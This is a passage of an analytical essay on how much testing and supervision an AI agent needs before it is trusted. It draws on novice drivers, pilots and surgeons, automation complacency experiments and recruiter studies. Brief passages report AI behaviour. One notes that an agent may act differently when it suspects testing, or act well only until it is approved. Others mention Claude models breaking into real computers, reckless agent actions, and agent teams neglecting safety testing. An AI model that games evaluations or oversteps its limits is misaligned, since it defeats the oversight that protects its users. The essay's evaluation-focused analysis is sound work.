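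That guarantee holds only if the sessions resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference when the testers know how often each task comes up in use compared with the tests, but the developer of a new product may not know that. Tests on short tasks are also a poor guide to long ones, on which agents fail more often, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview.

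Someone also has to judge whether each trial failed, and when there are thousands of long sessions, the judge is often another AI model. If it misses half the failures, *n* trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. Li and colleagues checked only a sample of a cheap judge's verdicts against labels they treated as correct, which in their experiment also came from AI models. This kept the guarantee valid and cut the number of these labels from 3,045 to 896, but it raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

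The count may have to start again whenever the model changes. Li and colleagues point out that if a failure rate can change arbitrarily between trials, past trials carry no information about the next one. The database agent needs 150 nights to do 3,000 jobs of any kind, so a supplier that replaces the model every four months will always interrupt the count before it finishes. Fixes can also restart the count. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's record of 118 failures by coding agents, most from a six-week period, found that the largest class, out-of-date documentation, kept recurring after new checks were added, and that some fixes caused new failures. Throwing away all the old evidence is probably too strict, since a new model usually resembles the old one, but there is no accepted way to decide how much to keep.

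More trials can't solve the problem if the system behaves differently under test. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who interferes with a system only after its approval. The same logic applies to a system that behaves well until it is approved. Even an agent with no hidden plan may be more careful when it suspects it is being tested, or less careful, as in the security exercises in which Claude models broke into real computers.

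### Evidence besides a clean record

The company with the database does not have to wait 41 years for 3,000 deletions, because it can copy the database and run the agent on the copies, perhaps thousands of times in a week. Butler and Finelli accept that such accelerated testing works for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. Accelerated testing does not help with flight controls, which take in about ten inputs a second, but it can help with agents because many of their riskiest actions are rare.

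Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the judge of its results could be trusted. To make simulations more realistic, developers can run a new model on a stream of real user requests before its release, as Li and colleagues describe.

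Testers can also count events more frequent than disasters. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing that self-driving cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, it would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month of driving for their fleet. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND report on a safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes may be the right thing to count, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing people, whether a person or a computer is driving.

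The company could likewise log each time a permission check stops an attempt to delete the wrong table. But near misses predict disasters only if the ratio between them stays roughly constant, and Mythos Preview's rarer but more dramatic reckless actions suggest that the ratio may change. After a change of model, the number of near misses could fall while the number of disasters stayed the same.

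Evidence about how a system was built can make up for a shortage of trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a failure, and that statisticians should include it openly instead of using a cautious bound. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but question the basis for the confidence. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer with no other information should still expect a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini put more trust in simple designs and in small changes to proven ones. A large AI model fits neither description well, because its behaviour comes from training and engineers can't work it out from a design.

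Mathematical proof is stronger evidence than testing where it applies. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design systems from the start so that proof is practical. But a proof covers a formal description of the system, which may leave out something important about the world. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, note that a planning program can fail even after its developers have removed every bug, because of how such programs work.

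The ordinary code around an agent is easier to verify than the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) proposes fixed checks that block a known forbidden step every time an agent attempts it. A rule that blocks any command to delete the customer table is short enough to verify completely, but such rules protect only against mistakes someone has foreseen.

Limiting the damage a failure can do reduces the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that engineers should never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. The company can similarly use backups. If a backup cuts the cost of a wrong deletion from $1 million to $1,000, the company can accept a failure rate 1,000 times higher for the same expected loss, and needs only 300 clean trials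 instead of 300,000.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable when the possible damage is very large. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The backup also has to work, but restoring it is a single fixed operation that the company can rehearse every week.

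## Evidence from new drivers, pilots and surgeons

Licensing authorities let people act alone on far less evidence than 3,000 trials without a failure. A driving test usually lasts less than an hour, and someone who passes can drive alone the same day. The accident records of newly licensed people are a natural place to look for a peak in harm at middling competence.

### The first months of driving alone

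Pnina Gershon and her colleagues put cameras in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and recorded them from their learner period through their first year of solo driving. According to *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*, a release from NICHD, the US child-health institute that led the study, the learners had crashes and near misses about as often as experienced adults. In the three months after they got their licences, they had eight times as many crashes and near misses as in the three months before. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the equipment also recorded miles driven, so more driving alone does not explain the increase.

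Once the teenagers passed the test, they no longer had to drive with an adult beside them, which explains the eightfold increase better than a sudden loss of skill would. An adult can point out a hazard, suggest an easier route or make a teenager behave. Behaviour clearly mattered, because hard braking, sharp turns and rapid acceleration became four times as common. Gershon told the journalist Lisa Rapaport that even licensed teenagers drive more safely with a parent as a passenger than alone.

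A learner driver's good record under a parent's supervision is partly due to the parent. *HazAPP*, a plan for a trial of better parental teaching, attributes over 45% of new drivers' crashes to failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard, and reports that parents mostly teach immediate matters such as handling the car. If the parent spots the hazards, neither of them finds out whether the learner would have. The same problem arises when a user corrects an AI coding assistant's mistakes.

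National records show a similar jump in accident risk after licensing. Gregersen, Nyberg and Berg (2003), in *Accident involvement among learner drivers*, counted 444 injury accidents during driving practice in Sweden from 1994 to 2000, against 13,657 during drivers' first two years with a licence. They put the risk after licensing at ten times the risk during practice. They also estimated that supervised practice prevented 30 times as many later accidents as it caused.

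Huh and Reif (2021), in *Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors*, found that motor vehicle deaths were 44% higher among American teenagers just above the minimum driving age than among those just below it, a difference of 4.92 per 100,000. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that each additional mile the teenagers drove carried six to nine times the risk of death that adult drivers face. Permission to drive therefore raised both exposure and the error rate in the formula for expected harm.

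*Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (Foss, Martell and colleagues, 2011) examined 256,975 crashes involving North Carolina drivers who had got their licences at 16 or 17. The crash rate per driver was highest in the first month after licensing and about 60% lower after three years. It was roughly proportional to *x*^(−0.273), where *x* is the number of months since the driver got the licence. The rate therefore fell by about 17% each time *x* doubled, such as from the second month to the fourth or from the sixth to the twelfth. The rate per mile probably fell faster still, because teenagers tend to drive more as they get older.

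These drivers had already driven under supervision for a year. Yet some of their fastest improvement was in seemingly simple manoeuvres, such as turning left or pulling out of a driveway. Youth explains part of the high early crash rate, but Foss and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which crashes fell sharply over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age people started driving.

Gershon's team, by contrast, found no fall in crashes and near misses over the first year. Their study followed only 90 teenagers, so it is much better evidence for an eightfold jump than against a 17% decline. Together, the records show that harm is low under supervision, highest at the start of solo driving and lower again with experience. The timing of this peak depends on when supervision ends. If the law let people drive alone from their first day, the crash rate would presumably be highest on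 that day, with no safe period before it.

### Adding authority in steps

Graduated licensing is meant to reduce the peak in crashes when new drivers start driving alone. In the United States, a new driver under 18 first drives with an adult, then alone with limits on driving at night, carrying several young passengers, or both, and later without these limits. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that states with laws rated "good" had 30% lower fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with laws rated "poor". NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports a smaller reduction of 8% to 14% among 16- and 17-year-olds. *At what stages of licensing do graduated driver licensing systems reduce crashes?* (2021) found that the greatest reduction in Queensland, Australia, was in the first month of solo driving, when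 crashes typically peak.

A study that stops at age 17 can't show what happens once the restrictions end. Masten, Foss and Marshall studied drivers aged 16 to 19 in every US state from 1986 to 2007, comparing periods with limits on both night driving and passengers to periods with neither. The results below come from their abstract, as reprinted in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011).

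| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference under strong programmes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| All four ages | not given | −3% | −8% to +3% |

If the percentages apply to the average rates in the table, a strong programme is associated with about seven fewer drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people aged 16, and five or six more per 100,000 aged 18. The study found no clear reduction across all four ages combined.

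One possible reason is that the restrictions postpone practice in difficult conditions, so an 18-year-old driving friends home at midnight may be doing it for the first time. Another is that some teenagers wait to get a licence until 18, when, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, the restrictions no longer apply. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* fits the second explanation. People who got their licences at 18 had 40.6 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first two months, compared with 26.0 for those who got them at 16. But people who wait may differ in other ways, such as having less access to a car for practice.

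The rates in the table are also per head of population, including people who don't drive, so some of the improvement at 16 may come from 16-year-olds driving less rather than driving better.

More recent data from Queensland suggest that each increase in authority can bring a new peak in crash risk. New drivers there spend at least a year under restrictions, including limits on carrying passengers at night, then move to a stage with fewer. Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025), in *Review of Queensland’s Learner Driver Program*, found that crash risk fell between the first and second six months of solo driving but was generally highest in the first year of the next stage. They had not expected this and called for an urgent investigation. The study measured risk per year of holding a licence, so the rise may partly reflect more driving. But these drivers also committed serious traffic offences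 at a much higher rate than any other group, so the way they drove probably mattered too.

A company that took the same approach with its database agent would let it rebuild indexes for a year before allowing it to delete tables. That is better than granting both permissions at once, but the agent's first month of deletions would still be risky, as a driver's first month alone is.

### The pilots' "killing zone"

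Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, argues in *The Killing Zone* (third edition, 2026; first published 2001) that pilots are in most danger between 50 and 350 hours of flying, when they have some experience but not much. His explanation, which is close to the idea of a competence gap, is that pilots at this stage feel they have mastered the aircraft but have little experience of rare emergencies.

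The trouble is that his evidence for the zone consists mainly of accident counts. A count can peak at a given level of experience simply because that's where most of the pilots are. In this invented example, flying gets steadily safer with experience:

| Pilot's total hours | Number of pilots | Hours each flies a year | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Accidents a year | Accidents a year per 10,000 pilots |
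|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10,000 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50–350 | 100,000 | 50 | 4 | 200 | 20 |
| 350–1,000 | 40,000 | 60 | 3 | 72 | 18 |
| Over 1,000 | 20,000 | 80 | 2 | 32 | 16 |

Pilots with 50–350 flight hours have 20 times as many accidents as the least experienced group, mostly because there are ten times as many of them. Accidents per pilot still peak in this group, though less sharply, because its members also fly more than beginners do. Accidents per hour flown fall from the start as pilots gain experience.

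AOPA, a US pilots' association, recommends measuring accidents per 100,000 flight hours, which it considers usually the most informative measure. That rate is the right one for judging a pilot's skill, but the peak in accidents per pilot would still matter to anyone who insures pilots by the year.

In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), William Knecht of the US Federal Aviation Administration tested how much of the killing zone is explained by the number of pilots at each level of experience. He first compared the number of accidents in each 100-hour band of experience with the number of accident-free pilots in that band. The correlation was 0.845, so differences in the number of pilots can account for about 71% (0.845 squared) of the variation in accident counts.

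He then calculated the number of accidents per pilot, using records of 67,687 people and 1,868 serious or fatal accidents from 2003 to 2007. Accident rates still rose early in pilots' careers, peaked and then declined, but the period of high risk was far broader than Craig's and might extend well beyond 2,000 hours.

Knecht calls these conclusions tentative. Few pilots in his data had flown many hours, and he considered the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without an instrument rating (a qualification for flying in cloud) and 500 hours for those with one. The later decline is therefore the less certain part of the curve, and without it there is no peak. He also calculated rates per pilot in each band rather than per hour flown that year, so some of the early rise could come from people flying more often once they have their licences, as in the invented example.

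His data do contain figures per hour for two broad groups. Pilots with an instrument rating had 2.3 serious or fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and pilots without one had 8.5. Yet over the 4.65 years of the study, 2.9% of the rated pilots and 2.6% of the unrated pilots had an accident. The rated pilots flew about 275 hours a year, roughly four times as much as the others, which cancelled out their advantage. The annual hours are estimates based on the pilots' own reports, and people who earn the rating may differ in other ways, but this is still good evidence that competence need not reduce total harm.

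Craig also compares student pilots with private pilots, who have passed their test. From 2012 to 2021 he counts one accident for every 243 students and one for every 46 private pilots, and he credits the students' better record to supervision by instructors. He divides ten years of accidents by the average number of pilots in a single year, so both rates are ten times too high, but the ratio between them is still about five. More seriously, he counts only students' solo accidents and doesn't adjust for how much each group flies alone. If the average private pilot flies five times as many hours without an instructor as the average student, the two groups have about the same accident rate per hour. The driving studies make his explanation plausible, but his figures can't establish it.

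### Surgeons learning a new operation

Around 1990, many experienced surgeons started removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery, working through small cuts with a camera. They were already qualified to operate alone. *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for a US health agency, reports that many learned the technique in two- or three-day courses. The most feared mistake was injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

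*The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) analysed 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals by 55 surgeons. There were 15 bile duct injuries, 90% of them within a surgeon's first 30 operations. If the records begin with each surgeon's first case, those early operations number at most 1,650. On that assumption, the injury rate was about 0.8% in the first 30 operations and about 0.02% afterwards, a roughly 40-fold difference.

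The surgeons started doing the operation alone almost as soon as they could do it at all, and most of the harm came straight away. Their general competence may even have contributed to the harm, because a hospital would be unlikely to let a novice try a new operation after a weekend course.

The curve is based on only fifteen injuries, and two or three more in later operations would have made it look much less steep. These surgeons may also have been unusually careful. Their overall injury rate was 0.17%, while *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, by MacFadyen and colleagues, reported 561 major injuries in 114,005 US operations from 1989 to 1995, or about 0.5%.

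*Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, by Tsang, Caluda and colleagues, reports one bile duct injury in 171 operations by senior trainees who had only traditional hands-on training. That is a rate of 0.6%, but by the reasoning testers apply to a nearly clean record, the true rate could be as high as 2.8%. The series is too small to show whether having an experienced colleague supervise surgeons' first cases helped.

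### When confidence outruns skill

Craig's account of the killing zone assumes that pilots overrate themselves after a little experience. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, tested whether beginners at other tasks do the same. In four of their six studies, people learned a task by trial and error, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few attempts they had formed theories about how to do the task, many of them wrong, and their confidence quickly rose above their accuracy. With more attempts they corrected some of these theories, and their confidence levelled off for a while.

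This seems to conflict with the better-known Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know least are the most overconfident. *The psychology of being a beginner* distinguishes complete beginners from people who have gained some knowledge. Both findings could be true if most of the low scorers in Dunning–Kruger studies already know a little.

Misdiagnoses in the zombie experiments harmed no one, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about accidents. New drivers also have other reasons for taking risks. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, followed newly qualified drivers and found that their thrill-seeking and their feelings about their new status changed, as well as their skill.

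Overconfidence matters in people partly because they often decide for themselves what to attempt. A pilot, for example, decides each day whether the weather is good enough to fly. An AI agent's owner mostly decides what the agent may do, so the owner's confidence may matter more than the agent's. Someone who has watched an agent succeed for a week is still a beginner at judging it, and may already have formed a mistaken theory of what it can be trusted with. Sanchez and Dunning did not test this, but their results give reason to worry about it.

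### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drivers and pilots can die from their own mistakes, and fear makes them more careful in at least some dangerous conditions. The teenagers in Virginia took fewer risks at night and on wet roads. An AI agent has no body to protect, so its caution has to come from its training or from limits that people impose. Surgeons are more like AI agents in this respect, because their mistakes injure their patients rather than themselves.

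People also learn on the job. A new driver's crash rate falls month after month without anyone intervening, so it makes sense to wait for the driver to gain experience. But an AI agent usually runs on a model that stays fixed between updates. Unless its owner gives it notes from earlier jobs or improves the checks around it, it may be as likely to delete the wrong table after a year of use as on its first day.

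Copying could make AI either safer or more dangerous than people. The 15 injuries in Moore and Bennett's study involved 13 surgeons, so what one surgeon learned by injuring a patient did not reliably protect the patients of the others. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can correct it in every copy, but until then every copy has the fault. New drivers join the roads gradually, among many experienced ones, while a company can start 1,000 copies of an untried agent on the same day.

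## Experiments on people who supervise partly reliable machines

Learner drivers have few crashes largely because an adult sits beside them. A company could similarly have an employee approve each table deletion by its database agent. But the adult sees plenty of mistakes, while the employee may see hardly any once the agent becomes fairly reliable. If the employee then stops looking closely, the agent could do more damage than a less reliable one would.

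### How a better machine can let more errors through

Let *m* be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches. The share of actions that go wrong despite the supervision is then

*p* = *m* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a machine errs in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Errors then get through in 1% of cases. If the machine improves to a 2% error rate but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors, they get through in 1.4% of cases, because they are five times rarer but the supervisor misses seven times as large a share of them. The supervisor would have to catch half of the better machine's errors to keep the rate at 1%.

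Once the machine's own error rate falls below 1%, it does better than the original pair even if the supervisor catches no errors. With these figures, then, improving the machine can increase harm only while its error rate is between 1% and 10%. Within that range, harm can rise even if the owner gives the machine no extra or higher-stakes work.

Over a year of 73 table deletions, an agent with a 10% error rate would propose about seven wrong ones, and the employee would catch all but one. An agent with a 2% error rate would propose one or two, and the employee, catching 30% of them, would stop one about every two years. In the meantime, the employee could easily conclude that checking was a waste of time.

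### Why supervisors lose skill and attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and that both jobs get harder as the machine improves.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. After watching a machine do the work for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people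 who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. The company will have the same problem when the last person who maintained its database by hand leaves.

Operators who take over from an automatic system also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

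Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor is even harder to check. A company that installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough can hardly expect people to spot the computer's bad decisions. The World Economic Forum article on oversight applies this to AI, noting that the leading model scores about 94% on a test of doctoral-level science, while human experts score about 65%. The problem is less severe where checking is easier than doing. For example, an employee doesn't need to maintain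 databases better than the agent to notice that it is about to delete a table called "customers".

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control, as the China Airlines autopilot did two years later. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. To keep operators' skills from fading, she mainly recommended practice, either by running the plant by hand for a short period each shift or by training on a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

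### Tests in flight and control-room simulators

Bainbridge's essay is mostly argument, and she did not measure how much worse people do when they supervise a more reliable machine. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested attention directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel, while also catching any malfunctions that an automatic detection system missed. For some participants, the system's detection rate stayed high or stayed low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant rate caught substantially fewer of its misses than people whose system kept switching.

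This shows that people relax when a machine is predictable, even if it is not reliable, since some of the constant systems performed poorly throughout. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. The main problem therefore seems to have been that other tasks competed for their attention, although the half-hour sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim about boredom. An employee who approves deletions between other jobs is more like the participants who also had to fly the aircraft.

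*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors in about 55% of cases where the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to detect the mistake.

Other experiments varied how much of the job the machine did. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a pattern that some of them found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such studies. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while the machine worked. But when it failed, people with more automation did worse, and they understood less about what the system was doing. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after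 the idea that taller trees fall harder.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure. Recovery suffered most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation for that change was −0.90, but it seems to rest on only two experiments. If the result holds up, it is a concern for people who supervise AI agents, because agents choose actions and carry them out.

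These studies varied how much of the work the machine did, not how often it was right, so they tested something closer to authority than to reliability. They also measured how well people recovered after a failure, so total harm could still fall if more automation made failures rare enough.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, and it is disputed whether the results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected harm to their handling of failures did not appear.

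Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation helped crews follow procedures, and it never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, so the crews had working automation to help them deal with it. For the awareness measure, crews had to say which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open.

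In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results are a poor guide to how people will perform in a control room. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found some support for this in another complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

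The objection about the valve seems the most serious, because an AI agent's supervisor, like a driver watching over a partly automated car, has to catch the machine's own errors, and the nuclear crews never faced any. But the experiment shows that automation need not make trained people lose track of what is going on around them, which is a reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect always holds.

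### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, presents a mathematical model in which a person and a machine together do worst when the machine is of middling quality. The person can follow the machine's recommendation without effort, or make an effort and find the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and making the effort subtracts from that. The person makes it only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than the amount subtracted. If that amount is 0.05, for example, the person won't check any recommendation with less than a 5% chance of being wrong.

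In the model, a person makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they check everything, and none with a perfect machine, even though they check nothing. With a machine in between, they accept some wrong recommendations. The model assumes that effort always finds the right answer, which overstates how accurate people are. Dell'Acqua says that without this assumption, the curve of results against machine quality would be shaped like a J instead of a U. Results would still dip as the machine improved, but a perfect machine would give much better results than a useless one.

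To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which judgments were right. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost all of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

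Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent nine or ten seconds longer, and those with the 85% AI spent about the same time as those without AI. The weaker AI made people work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them put in less effort than they would have alone.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), a critique of the experiment, Jason Collins calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap between the two AI groups (*p* = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was clearer, but still borderline, on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

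Collins concludes instead that the company should have removed the recruiters, because the better AI would have been right 85% of the time alone and their involvement lowered that to 74%. He also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI and described its mistakes as "a few" instead of "some", so the wording might explain the results. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

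Although the two groups were about equally accurate, they made very different mistakes. Recruiters followed the weaker AI's recommendation 53% of the time and the better AI's 74% of the time. Each decision was a simple yes or no, so departing from a wrong recommendation always gave the right answer, and departing from a right one always gave the wrong answer. That makes it possible to estimate how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught:

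| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation is wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Recruiter departs from the AI | 47 | 26 |
| AI errors corrected (estimate) | 24 | 8 |
| AI errors let through (estimate) | 1 | 7 |
| Correct recommendations overturned (estimate) | 23 | 18 |

On this estimate, recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors but only half of the better AI's, so more errors got through with the better AI. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, but the figures are rough because they treat adjusted averages as exact. Overall accuracy hardly changed because recruiters with the better AI also overturned fewer of its correct recommendations.

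The formula at the start of this section leaves out such false alarms, and how much they matter depends on the job. Dell'Acqua's accuracy score counted both kinds of mistake equally, so Collins's advice makes sense for the applications. But a suspicious supervisor would be well worth having at the company, because wrongly blocking a deletion leaves an unneeded table on the disk for a while, whereas letting a wrong deletion through could cost $1 million.

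### People who check current AI tools

People who approve AI agents' actions may catch far fewer than the 30% of errors in the example. The paid testers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a supervisor would reduce a machine's errors only from 2% to 1.7%. We can't tell from this figure whether the testers would have caught more if the agent had been less reliable.

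The way a company presents an AI tool may also affect how carefully people check it. According to Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, employees became lazier when they worked with AI tools made to seem human (Fortune, 2026). The same article describes a 2025 study in which experienced software engineers took longer with AI than without it, because they spent extra time debugging its code. This fits the finding that people work harder with a weaker AI, though the engineers may simply have had more to fix.

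The World Economic Forum article says that people who oversee AI should regularly do the work without it, and that rules should require them to show they can override the system. The company could similarly give its employee practice batches of deletions on a copy of the database, with some wrong ones mixed in. That would keep the employee in practice and measure the catch rate, which the company otherwise has to guess. Bainbridge warned against making a real machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it, but practice on a copy avoids that problem.

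### AI agents that check each other

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents can also check less when they share a job. If the company has a second agent do the checking, that agent might therefore check less too, even though software doesn't get bored or forget how databases work. In one task, the researchers asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both on the patient records they used. They gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager agent that divided it among eight coding agents.

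With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The transcripts suggest this was because teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous failures, and were less likely to fix those they found. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models tested.

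The agents kept to their own parts of the program and treated the safety of the whole as somebody else's job, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. This differs from the problem Bainbridge described, because the agents had not lost any skill. An employee and an agent could fall into the same habit if each left the other to check the table's name.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked well for three of the five models but unevenly for the other two. Combining this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. The specification alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

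The results show no steady trend in the problem as models improve. On the sepsis task, the gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and only one to five points for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task. All five were Claude models, and a checker from another developer might behave differently.

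## Operating records of partly automated machines

In these experiments, a missed error hurt nobody. The accident records of cars, missile batteries and airliners come from real use, so they are a more direct test of whether harm is greatest while a machine can act but can't yet be relied on.

### Cars that still need a driver

Many new cars have partial automation. They can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver is in the same position as the supervisors in the experiments, whose attention drifted. If intermediate competence is dangerous, cars with partial automation should crash more often than similar cars without it.

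Partial automation does not seem to change how often cars crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reported on insurance claims and police records for Nissan and BMW models that had been on the road for years. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding partial automation made no further difference.

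The police records, from 17 states, looked better for Rogues with partial automation, though the system itself may not be the reason. Front-to-rear crashes were 49% rarer in Rogues with warning and braking than in Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and 62% rarer in those that also had partial automation. But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to turn the system on. Better headlights may explain some of the extra benefit, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them and the gap was widest in the dark. For the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

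The president of IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like power windows. This is some evidence against selling it as a safety feature, but also against the claim that partial automation is the most dangerous kind. The records can't rule out a danger, though, because they don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it raised their risk by 30% while it was on, their overall crash rate would rise by only 3%, which would be easy to miss.

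Emergency braking, the feature with the clear benefit, has much narrower authority. It takes over briefly when a crash is imminent and otherwise leaves the driver in control.

### Uber's test car and Cruise's robotaxi

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

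According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", so it failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

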